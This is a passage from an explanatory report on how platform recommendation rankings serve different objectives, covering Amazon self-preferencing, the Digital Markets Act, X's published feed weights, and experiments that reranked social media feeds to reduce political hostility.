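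Both studies compare products that are alike in the data researchers can see. Amazon has more data, such as how often customers return an item. If customers return Amazon's own towels less often than others with the same price and rating, a ranking designed only to satisfy customers would also place Amazon's towels higher. The studies establish that Amazon's brands ranked higher than their visible features explain, but not why.

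### Franck and Peitz's sixteen objectives

Self-preferencing is one of several objectives a ranking can serve. Franck and Peitz (2026) distinguish sixteen in *Recommendation Power*. Their benchmark is independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no stake in the outcome would recommend. The other fifteen may give a platform reason to depart from it systematically. The table lists them in three groups, with a possible example of each.

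| Group | Objective | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate value | Third-party transaction monetisation | Putting sellers who pay a higher commission first |
| | Own-offer monetisation | Sabre listing American's flights first |
| | End-user surplus extraction | Showing dearer hotels to people who seem willing to pay more |
| | Sponsored recommendation | Practice Fusion's pain alert |
| | Advertising inventory generation | Favouring videos that leave room for more advertisements |
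| | Preference learning | Showing a new product to find out who likes it |
| Future value | Engagement and retention | Choosing posts that bring people back tomorrow |
| | Perception shaping | Showing bargains first so that the whole shop seems cheap |
| | Operational demand steering | Promoting restaurants near idle couriers |
| | Ecosystem dependence | Recommending apps that work only with the operator's devices |
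| | Preserving the gateway | Demoting sellers who invite customers to buy from them directly |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion | Spreading a paying campaign's message |
| | Ideological and social influence | Promoting the owner's political views |
| | Welfare and public interest | Google Maps' low-carbon routes |
| | Platform integrity and safety | Demoting sellers suspected of fraud |

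Departures from the benchmark are not always selfish or bad for the user. Demoting suspected fraudsters usually helps the user, and favouring low-carbon routes helps other people. Applying the benchmark also requires deciding what a user truly wants, which is difficult.

Franck and Peitz conclude that the Digital Markets Act protects certain choices and rights of access rather than regulating the power to recommend as such. It does this through duties on ranking, data and transparency, and a ban on circumventing them. Article 6(5) applies most directly to own-offer monetisation, and also to ecosystem dependence when the favoured product ties the user to the company. The Act also limits how gatekeepers may combine personal data across their services without consent, which restricts some preference learning. Another provision lets app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere,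 so it is relevant to preserving the gateway. Google received a separate €430 million fine in July for breaking that provision.

The Digital Markets Act mostly doesn't restrict ranking for engagement. A gatekeeper may rank content to maximise the time users spend, provided that it doesn't favour its own services, and it may promote its owner's opinions if they are not products. The Digital Services Act, a companion law, addresses some of the risks of these practices.

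### Why a design does not reveal its objective

Several of the objectives in the table can produce the same page. Suppose a marketplace sells its own towel and a rival's, earning $6 on each sale of its own and a $2 commission on each sale of the rival's. Of the shoppers who see the marketplace's own towel, 5% would buy it in the first case below and 7% in the second. In both cases, 6% of those who see the rival's towel would buy it.

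| Chance of selling own towel | Expected earnings, own and rival | First if ranked by earnings | First if ranked by chance of sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.30 and $0.12 | Own | Rival |
| 7% | $0.42 and $0.12 | Own | Own |

In the second case, both rules give the same order, so an observer who finds the marketplace's towel on top learns nothing about the objective. The rules give different orders only in the first case, and to recognise that case she needs to know the chances of sale, which the marketplace has but she does not.

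Sales figures can mislead, since a product in first place sells more partly because of its position. If a marketplace once favoured its own towel and later switched to ranking by past sales, the towel might stay on top because of the sales it gained from its earlier advantage. Rival towels would then be no better off, even though the marketplace no longer favoured its own.

Franck and Peitz call this the inferential gap between design and objective, and discuss it in terms of counterfactuals, incentives and effects. Each gives partial evidence. To test a counterfactual, an auditor with internal access could swap the ownership labels, rerun the ranking and see whether the order changes. That would catch an explicit bonus for the operator's products, but it would miss a criterion that doesn't use ownership labels, such as the preference for single-airline connections. Incentives show who would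 gain from a bias, and here the marketplace earns $4 more on each of its own towels. But a firm may resist the temptation, or may have had a better reason for the same choice, as with YouTube's move to watch time. The Amazon studies measure effects, which show who won and lost, but the same effects can arise by accident.

Internal documents can reveal a tool's purpose when its output does not. Prosecutors learned the purpose of Practice Fusion's alert from the company's pitches and emails, because the alert's menu of treatments could not have revealed it. A regulator that had to find such documents in every case would act slowly and rarely. The 1984 rule and Article 6(5) avoid this problem because they apply to how the operator treats its own products, regardless of its intent.

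### Neutrality and what is best for the user

An airline's ownership of the screen is a bad reason to list its flights first, and people can agree on that without agreeing on the ideal order. A neutrality rule forbids ranking flights on that basis and leaves the rest of the objective to the operator. Such a rule is most useful where the operator competes with the companies it ranks and users seldom look beyond the top results, as with Sabre in the early 1980s. Disclosure alone would have done little for passengers who never saw the screen.

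However, the rule doesn't set an objective for the ranking. Flights and hotels still have to be ranked by some criterion, and any criterion favours somebody. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the Digital Markets Act leaves too much to the regulator for this reason. It says the Act isn't based on measurable harm to consumers and provides no way to tell when a market has become fair enough. Alphabet (2025), Google's parent company, complained that it had made over 40 submissions on possible ways to comply with Article 6(5) without reaching agreement on how its results should look.

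The airline rule was less open to this complaint, at least at first, because it is possible to check whether a formula uses an airline's identity. Whether a map with eleven buttons is more prominent than a link with a photograph is partly a matter of judgement. Everyone can also compare flights by journey time and price. Even so, the department had to add requirements about connections thirteen years later, so a narrow rule does not stay simple once companies have learnt to work within it.

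A neutral ranking may also serve users worse than a biased one. Someone who searches for a restaurant probably wants to see where it is, and a map on the results page saves her a step. If Google removes the map because it cannot offer every competitor the same space, it complies with the law but makes her search less convenient. Similarly, Pires and colleagues cite a study by Donnelly and others in which some personalisation left all parties better off than a list of best-sellers, although the list applied the same rule to every shopper and seller.

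The benefit of integration justifies asking for evidence, but it gives little reason to trust the operator's own account of that benefit. American could have said that its flights came first because passengers liked them. A useful test for Google would be to assign European searchers at random to the old or new layout, give them long enough to get used to the change, and record what they booked, what they paid and whether they were satisfied. If people retyped more queries in the first weeks, the new page could be worse or just unfamiliar. Google can run this experiment at any time, but people outside the company would have to choose the measures and see all the results.

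## X's engagement-ranked feed

Outsiders know more about X's feed than about Google's results page. X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code that ranks its "For You" feed, and a group of economists has tested the feed on thousands of users without the company's help.

### How the feed scores a post

The For You feed draws on posts from accounts the user follows and posts that the system finds for her across the whole platform, according to xAI's *x algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code. A model based on Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, then predicts how she would react to each post.

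According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the model in the August 2026 code made about sixty predictions per post, from the chance that the user would reply to the number of seconds she would look at it. The post's score is a weighted sum of these predictions, and some of the weights are negative. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a report has a weight of −234, so a 0.1% chance of a report lowers the score by 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds add as much as a certain like.

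Following an account affects both how its posts are scored and whether they can appear at all, which a separate system decides. That system skips 26 of its checks when the user follows the author. A spam filter that wrongly catches a post may therefore hide it only from users who don't follow the author.

### What X changed in 2026

The biggest known changes concern replies. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), examined the formula Twitter published in 2023, which appeared to give a reply 27 times the weight of a repost, or 75 times if the post's author answered. By August 2026, an ordinary reply had about five times the weight of a repost.

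Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged in August that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed, since angry replies led the system to show people more of the same. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Bier said X had given this prediction a 15-fold boost for friends' posts the month before, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The boost in the August code is smaller and applies only to original posts. It adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the reader and the author follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large.

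Even a fourfold boost can reorder a feed. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will reply to a stranger's provocative post and a 4% chance that she will reply to a friend's holiday photo. After the discount for accounts she doesn't follow, replies add 0.10 × 5 × 0.75 = 0.375 to the stranger's post. For the photo, replies used to add 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 and now add 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. The photo overtakes the provocative post, although the model still predicts that she is more likely to reply to the stranger. Only X has the data to check whether this cut ragebait as much as Bier said.

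Mick reports that X's early December code now labels posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the label for replies, the ranking ignores predicted replies to such posts. The public files don't include the final switch for this penalty.

In October Musk also announced that X was working to predict how long people look at posts and identify which posts they read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that X did not explain when this would reach users or how much it would count relative to likes and replies.

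### Who can alter the weights

X's engineers can change the weights in the live feed without installing new software, according to a developer's walkthrough of the May code (nisalrenuja, 2026). They do so often. Mick's list has five different values for the "not interested" penalty between August and early December. Musk owns the company and announces some of the changes himself.

X's vice-president of product said that its engineers would consider code submitted by the public, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026). X still decides what to accept. A commenter on the same page pointed out that copying and improving the code, the usual remedy with open-source software, is of little use here because a copy has neither X's users nor their posts.

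The public code is also incomplete. The blogger onyxdigital found in *Demoted, but not labelled* that it omits the instructions for the language model that judges whether replies are coordinated spam. According to a comment in the code, X left them out to make the system harder to game. The motive is reasonable, but the omission keeps outsiders from seeing what counts as spam. They also cannot tell from the public files whether the live feed runs on the same code. In July Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

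A user can influence her feed by following accounts or marking posts "not interested", and feed-choice laws such as Australia's are meant to give people more control.

### Why a platform can fail the people it wants to please

Ranking for engagement could harm users even if X had no advertisements to sell. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or she may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. An empty salad bowl would be better evidence that she wanted more.

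The host's mistake is to read behaviour as preference. Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two selves, one impulsive and one thoughtful, and treat the thoughtful self's preferences as her real ones. After each post, the impulsive self may carry her straight on to the next. Only when it doesn't can the thoughtful self decide whether to leave. Three numbers describe the feed:

- Value, v, is what an average post is worth to her thoughtful self while she still wants to be there.
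- Span, q, is the probability, after each post, that she still wants more.
- Moreishness, p, is the probability that a post pulls her on to the next one whether she wants it or not.

Let the time a post takes be worth 1 to her if she spends it on something else. On average she wants 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − 1 from each. After that the posts are worth nothing to her, but she views another p/(1 − p) of them on impulse, losing 1 each time. This gives

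posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net gain = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

In the table below, an average post is always worth 1.5.

| Feed | Span | Moreishness | Posts she wants | Posts she views | Net gain per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Longer span | 0.923 | 0.50 | 13 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 19, if she visits | −4 |

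Making the feed more moreish raises engagement from 11 posts to 14 and cuts the user's gain from 4 to 1. Lengthening the span raises engagement by the same amount but increases her gain to 5.5. A platform that tested both changes and measured only the length of visits would rate them equally good.

If the platform keeps increasing moreishness, visits get longer until p passes five sixths. Beyond that, a visit would leave her worse off, so she stops coming. Engagement therefore rises steadily and then collapses, which may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. This assumes that her thoughtful self knows how her visits usually go. If she underestimated how long she would stay, she would keep visiting, and each visit would leave her worse off.

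On this account, predicting viewing time more accurately won't necessarily help X's users, because that time includes time they regret. Knowing that someone read to the end is not much better, since people also finish things they wish they hadn't started. A click on "not interested" is probably more informative because it is deliberate. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could learn which of their content is moreish by combining behavioural data with even small amounts of other data. X would also have to want this information, and because it sells advertising, it can profit from long visits whether or not users regret them.

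### What users say they want

Several studies have asked users directly about posts in their feeds. In February 2023, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest posts from the accounts they followed. It asked users about every post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

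Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the posts in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political posts less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. Of the algorithm's political posts, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. However, the algorithm showed users a larger share of posts from those opponents, who wrote 16% of the political posts it chose and 11% of those in the chronological feed.

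The researchers also re-sorted each user's twenty or so posts by the user's own answers. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing posts from the other side. Hostility towards the user's opponents did not fall. People who say they want a calmer feed may mean one in which nobody attacks their own side. There may also have been few civil posts from opponents to show, because each user had only about twenty posts and an engagement algorithm had picked half of them.

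In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) point to replies as the source of the mismatch between X's feed and users' values. The Stanford-led study observed 715 users in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but replied to things they disagreed with. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but X's algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from more common actions, according to 404 Media. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein did not know whether that was because X had more right-wing content or because Democrats argued more with posts they disliked. The study only observed users, so its evidence about what the algorithm learned is indirect.

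In smaller studies, too, what people engaged with differed from what they said they wanted. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media. They said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers excluded people without this gap from the interviews, which ruled out only four. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people rank posts by values they chose, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones.

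This evidence doesn't show that stated preferences are the true ones, since people can easily tell a researcher that they want serious news even if they don't. But the gap is hard to dismiss for that reason in Milli and colleagues' study, where people judged particular posts that they had just read.

### Turning the algorithm on and off

X let its users choose between For You and a chronological feed called "Following", which made an independent experiment possible. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov in summer 2023. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

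Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for chronological users and off for algorithmic users. The effects below are in percentage points, relative to similar users who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
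|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the engagement-ranked feed on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The researchers combined every question about policy and current events into one index, and switching the feed on moved it 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile, a small change for one person but a large one for a default setting that reaches most of a platform's users.

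Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own side and the other. The estimates were precise, so a large effect is unlikely. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues change faster than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to shift.

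The asymmetry was the most surprising result, and the researchers attribute it to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists and demoted those of traditional news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow some of these activists, while those who switched it off kept following the ones they had already followed, so their chronological feed still showed those activists' posts. The last row of the table is consistent with this explanation.

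This may not be the whole explanation. The people who switched the algorithm on had earlier rejected X's default, so they may respond to the algorithm differently from the majority who had accepted the default. The data on followed accounts also cover fewer than half of the participants. But a small sample can't explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, because that part of the experiment had three times as many people as the part that switched it on.

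These results also help explain a well-known null result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Those users saw a substantially different mix of political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. The experiment only tested switching an algorithm off, which had no effect on attitudes on X either. It is therefore weaker evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence than many readers assumed.

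Even so, Facebook's algorithm may never have changed its users' minds, since the platforms differ in their content and owners. To find out, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for people who had not used it, and few such people are left on a platform where it is the default.

Both experiments also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. If ranking by engagement leads politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, those posts also reach chronological feeds, and comparing the two feeds misses that part of the effect. X has since replaced the ranking model and cut the weight of replies, so the size and direction of today's effect are unknown.

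### A political effect without a known political objective

The experiment can't show that Musk's platform moved people to the right because Musk wanted it to. An algorithm designed without a political aim would have the same effect if conservative activists wrote the posts that people were most likely to answer. The published weights apply to what readers do, such as replying or reporting, not to a post's politics.

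The history also suggests that Musk's politics don't fully explain why the feed favours right-wing content. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured such content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform. Their own experiment took place about a year before Musk publicly endorsed Trump.

On the other hand, Musk had the power to change the ranking, and engineers had reason to care how his posts did. CSMaP noted that in 2023 the company's system for testing changes included metrics for Musk's account. This suggests that someone at the company cared how changes affected his posts, though measuring that effect is not the same as promoting them.

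An auditor with access to the 2023 model could look for a deliberate bonus by checking whether conservative posts ranked higher than others with the same predicted engagement. As in the Practice Fusion case, showing why the company chose its weights would probably require internal documents.

Similarly, Meta's null result doesn't prove that Facebook's feed had no political objective, because an attempt to persuade people can fail.

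## Experiments that gave social media feeds a social objective

The experiments that switched X's and Meta's algorithms on or off compared rankings the platforms already had, so they could not show how people would respond to a feed with a different objective, such as reducing hostility between Democrats and Republicans. Two large experiments have since tested such objectives on real feeds without the platforms' help. Both slightly reduced hostility towards the other party, but neither found a lasting improvement in participants' mood or wellbeing.

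### Reranking a feed inside the browser

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests posts from X's server and receives a batch of about 35, including five advertisements. A browser extension can intercept this batch before the page displays it and send the text of the posts to the researchers' server, which scores and reorders them. The page then shows the posts in the new order. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, compares the method to an ad blocker. The extension can also place short surveys among the posts, as *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes. The process adds a delay of up to a few seconds, so the control group's posts are also sent to the researchers' server and returned in their original order.

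The method doesn't work in phone apps, where most people use social media. It can move a post that X has sent down the feed but can't request a better one, so researchers who want to add posts have to collect them elsewhere. Like the X and Meta experiments, it changes only the participants' feeds, so it can't measure any effect of the ranking on what other people write.

Allen and Tucker (2025) note in *Platform-independent experiments on social media* that experiments on a platform's features generally need the platform's cooperation, which is rare, and that later changes to the platform may invalidate the findings. Experiments that use an extension don't need this cooperation, but their results can go out of date just as quickly.

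### Raising and lowering hostile posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment that used such an extension with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features: dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to working with the other party, distrust of people in general, unwillingness to mix with the other side, and rejection of facts that favour the other side. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. Before the researchers changed the feeds, about a third of participants' political posts, or a tenth of all posts they were shown, were hostile by this standard.

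The researchers ran two separate trials, each with its own control group. Participants saw an unaltered feed for three days. Then, for a week, one trial moved hostile posts down the feed and the other moved them up. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and fuller manuscript, gives the penalty as the post's position times its score times ten. A post in third place with four hostile features therefore fell by more than a hundred places. Half the participants saw fewer than about 94 posts a day, so many of them never scrolled that far, and exposure to hostile posts fell by 91%.

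Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that the team, concerned about censorship, did not remove any posts. For most readers, though, a post a hundred places down the feed is effectively removed.

The researchers raised exposure by 23% by inserting hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same politics. The table gives the effects on 100-point scales, relative to the control groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

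| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

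The changes in warmth are about as large as the change across the United States over three years. Some of the intervals nearly reach zero, so the lasting effect could be a fraction of a point. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because the trials moved people in opposite directions, as predicted, and the surveys during and after the experiment gave consistent results.

Surprisingly, raising exposure to hostile posts by 23% had as large an effect as lowering it by 91%. The inserted posts came from the hundred with the highest hostility scores, so they may have been more hostile than the posts the other trial pushed down. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a real difference between the two effects.

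The effects on emotions appeared only while people were using the feed. The final survey showed no reliable difference in how often they had felt various emotions on social media over the past week. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) reports less anger and sadness but does not mention this survey result. Neither trial changed how calm or excited people felt.

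Neither trial significantly affected time spent, visits, reposts or likes. Most participants (74%) reported that the extension had not affected their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment included only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. It did not test whether the changes in warmth lasted.

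### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested more objectives for longer. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five rankings, which changed their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds together between September 2024 and February 2025. "Prosocial" here means intended to benefit others and improve relations between groups.

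Three of the rankings came from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a contest that received 21 entries. A panel of judges, mostly academics, chose eight finalists. The research team added two rankings of its own, based on text classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that also helped pay for testing them.

| Ranking | What it did | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity, respect or reasoning | Research team |
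| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage | Research team |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict political stereotypes, such as a conservative supporting a Democrat | Contest |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should find valuable | Contest |
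| Add News | Added reports from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics on topics the user already saw, up to 15% of her posts | Contest |

Bridging-based ranking promotes material that people on opposing sides both value. Diverse Approval applied this idea most directly. A language model rated each candidate post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat would find it, and again for an average Republican. The lower rating became the post's score, and a post needed at least 3 to qualify. A post rated 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans would therefore fail, while one rated 3 and 4 would qualify, even though both average 3.5.

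Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X, also selects notes for approval across groups, but it uses ratings from people. Diverse Approval used a model's predictions of approval, which the team did not systematically check. A weak result for this ranking would therefore be little evidence of how a feed based on both sides' actual approval would perform.

The research team's own rankings looked for bridging in the wording of a post. The version that also moved toxic posts down used the formula

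score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where bridging is the average of six good qualities, persuasion covers tactics such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and toxicity covers insults and threats. A heartfelt but abusive post might get 0.5 for bridging, 0.2 for persuasion and 0.6 for toxicity, for a score of 0.1. A blander post with 0.3 for bridging and nothing bad in it would score 0.3 and come first. If the ranking counted only bridging, the abusive post would win.

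Such qualities are hard to measure. The team dropped a nuance classifier because it mostly detected long comments, and a profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive comments.

### What the five rankings changed

In *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024) registered ten primary outcomes before the experiment began: mental health, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for it, affective polarization, empathy for the other side, political knowledge, meaningful connections on the platforms, other experiences there, negative emotions, and time or activity on social media. Registering them in advance makes it harder to report only the outcomes that turn out well. The paper merges meaningful connections and other experiences, which were measured with the same questionnaire.

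The research team also planned in advance to average the effects of all five rankings. The results below are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Social trust was a secondary outcome.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Quality of experience on the platforms | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
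| Mental health and wellbeing | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 |
| Empathy for the other side | 0.012 | −0.043 to 0.067 |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.020 | −0.015 to 0.055 |
| Belief that the other side supports violence | 0.018 | −0.035 to 0.071 |
| Political knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to 0.066 |
| Trust in other people | 0.062 | 0.005 to 0.119 |

The drop in polarization was barely statistically significant, and with so many outcomes measured, one such result would be weak evidence by itself. It is more believable because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect.

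Stray and colleagues also report the effect as a fall of 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one. The gap averaged about 40 degrees. Taken alone, this fall is not significant at the 5% level, since its confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1. It also isn't directly comparable with the 2.1 degrees in the X experiment, which measured only warmth towards the other party. In Stray and colleagues' longer study, part of the estimated change came from people cooling towards their own party.

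The surveys covered less than the full six months. The team started its own two rankings on 6 September and the contest's rankings in early October (21 October on Facebook). The final survey was in mid-January, after three to four months of treatment.

The rankings differed in their effects on users. In the table below, an asterisk marks effects that are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Experience | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X | Minutes a day on Reddit |
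|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The study does not show which ranking reduced polarization most, because the differences between them are smaller than the uncertainty. Add News did not make people better informed, although that was its main purpose. Changes in political knowledge also differed by party, which the average does not show. Knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who did not lean Democratic and did not change significantly among those who did.

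Across all rankings, Stray and colleagues report that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.20 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. These figures nearly match the paper's separate estimates for the two Jigsaw-based rankings, but the five effects on X in the table average only 0.13 minutes. The discrepancy probably comes from the statistical model, which compares people who are the same number of days into treatment on the same date. The control group started at the same time as the September rankings, so the October rankings seem to have had no comparison group. If so, the 0.32-minute increase on X is an estimate for the two Jigsaw-based rankings only.

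Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small and sometimes positive, and conclude that a healthier ranking need not hurt a platform's business. That holds better for X than for the others. Participants spent only a few minutes a day on these sites on their computers, so even small changes in time were large as percentages. The two Jigsaw-based rankings cut Facebook use by about 7% and Reddit use by about 11%, and a company that sells advertising would not consider a 7% loss small. The 11% rise on X suggests that X's own ranking was not getting as much of these users' time as it could have. But more time is not necessarily good for users, because a feed can also hold people longer by making them crave more of it.

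### A benefit to the user or to society

Much of the intended benefit of a feed with a social objective goes to people other than the user, as with Google's low-carbon routes. A user who feels less hostile towards her opponents may treat them better, which would benefit them even if they never use the platform.

It is uncertain whether society gains much from reducing affective polarization. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little connection between it and support for violence or undemocratic behaviour. Their experiment slightly reduced polarization without detectably reducing support for partisan violence. The rise in general trust is more encouraging.

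The surveys detected little benefit to the users themselves. Average wellbeing did not change, though the interval includes an improvement as large as the fall in polarization. Participants' experience of the platforms became slightly worse, as measured by questions about whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learnt something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. In the shorter experiment, people felt less angry and sad while reading, which is a benefit to them even if it soon passes. The longer study asked a similar question in the feed but got too few answers to confirm or contradict this finding.

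Reducing polarization doesn't always make users' experience worse. "Add News" reduced polarization and worsened the experience, but "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarization by about as much with no clear effect on experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that the experience may have worsened because news can be depressing, because posts that contradict a person's beliefs can be unpleasant, or because the rankings replaced posts people valued. The last explanation cannot apply to "Add News", which removed nothing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the teams had little chance to test their rankings on users first.

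A third experiment, in which researchers built whole feeds for 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky, found a clearer benefit to users. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that one feed ranked posts by engagement, one ranked them by time, and one reduced the influence of people who post very often. After the 2024 election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. The engagement feed was the researchers' own imitation of those on large platforms, so the result does not show that users of X or Facebook would prefer the change.

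None of this shows that participants wanted a less polarizing feed. Recruits to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge learnt that researchers were studying the effects of social media and trying to improve the user experience, and that they would make small changes to what recruits saw. The invitation did not mention reducing political hostility. Piccardi and colleagues also told participants only the essentials about the purpose. Both teams had good reason to say little about the aim, since people who know it may adjust their answers. But participants only agreed to an altered feed in exchange for payment; they did not choose its objective.

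Users' stated preferences may also conflict with the goal of reducing polarization. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted Twitter feeds by those preferences, the feeds lost posts from the other political side but kept attacks on it. A bridging algorithm would do nearly the opposite, keeping the other side's posts and removing the attacks.

### Objections and the researchers' replies

A change of 1.5 degrees in a 40-degree gap is small. One-off efforts to reduce polarization, such as conversations and advertisements, achieve 5.4 degrees on average, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite. They argue that those effects tend to fade, whereas a platform can keep a ranking in place indefinitely and apply it to everyone at once. They also expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, because people who are less polarized share less polarizing posts, and politicians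 and journalists would have less reason to write angry ones.

These predictions are reasonable, but the experiment could not test them. Writers might also learn to imitate the compassion or curiosity that a classifier rewards, much as American Airlines allegedly adjusted its journey times to suit Sabre's ranking. The last survey took place while the extension was still running, so it does not show how long the effect would last after users returned to the ordinary feed.

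The extension also did not change feeds on phones. Recruits to the longer study had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so many still saw the usual rankings for much of the day. Stray and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates too low. That is plausible for polarization, but the estimated harm to users' experience would be too low for the same reason. People who mostly use computers may also differ from other users.

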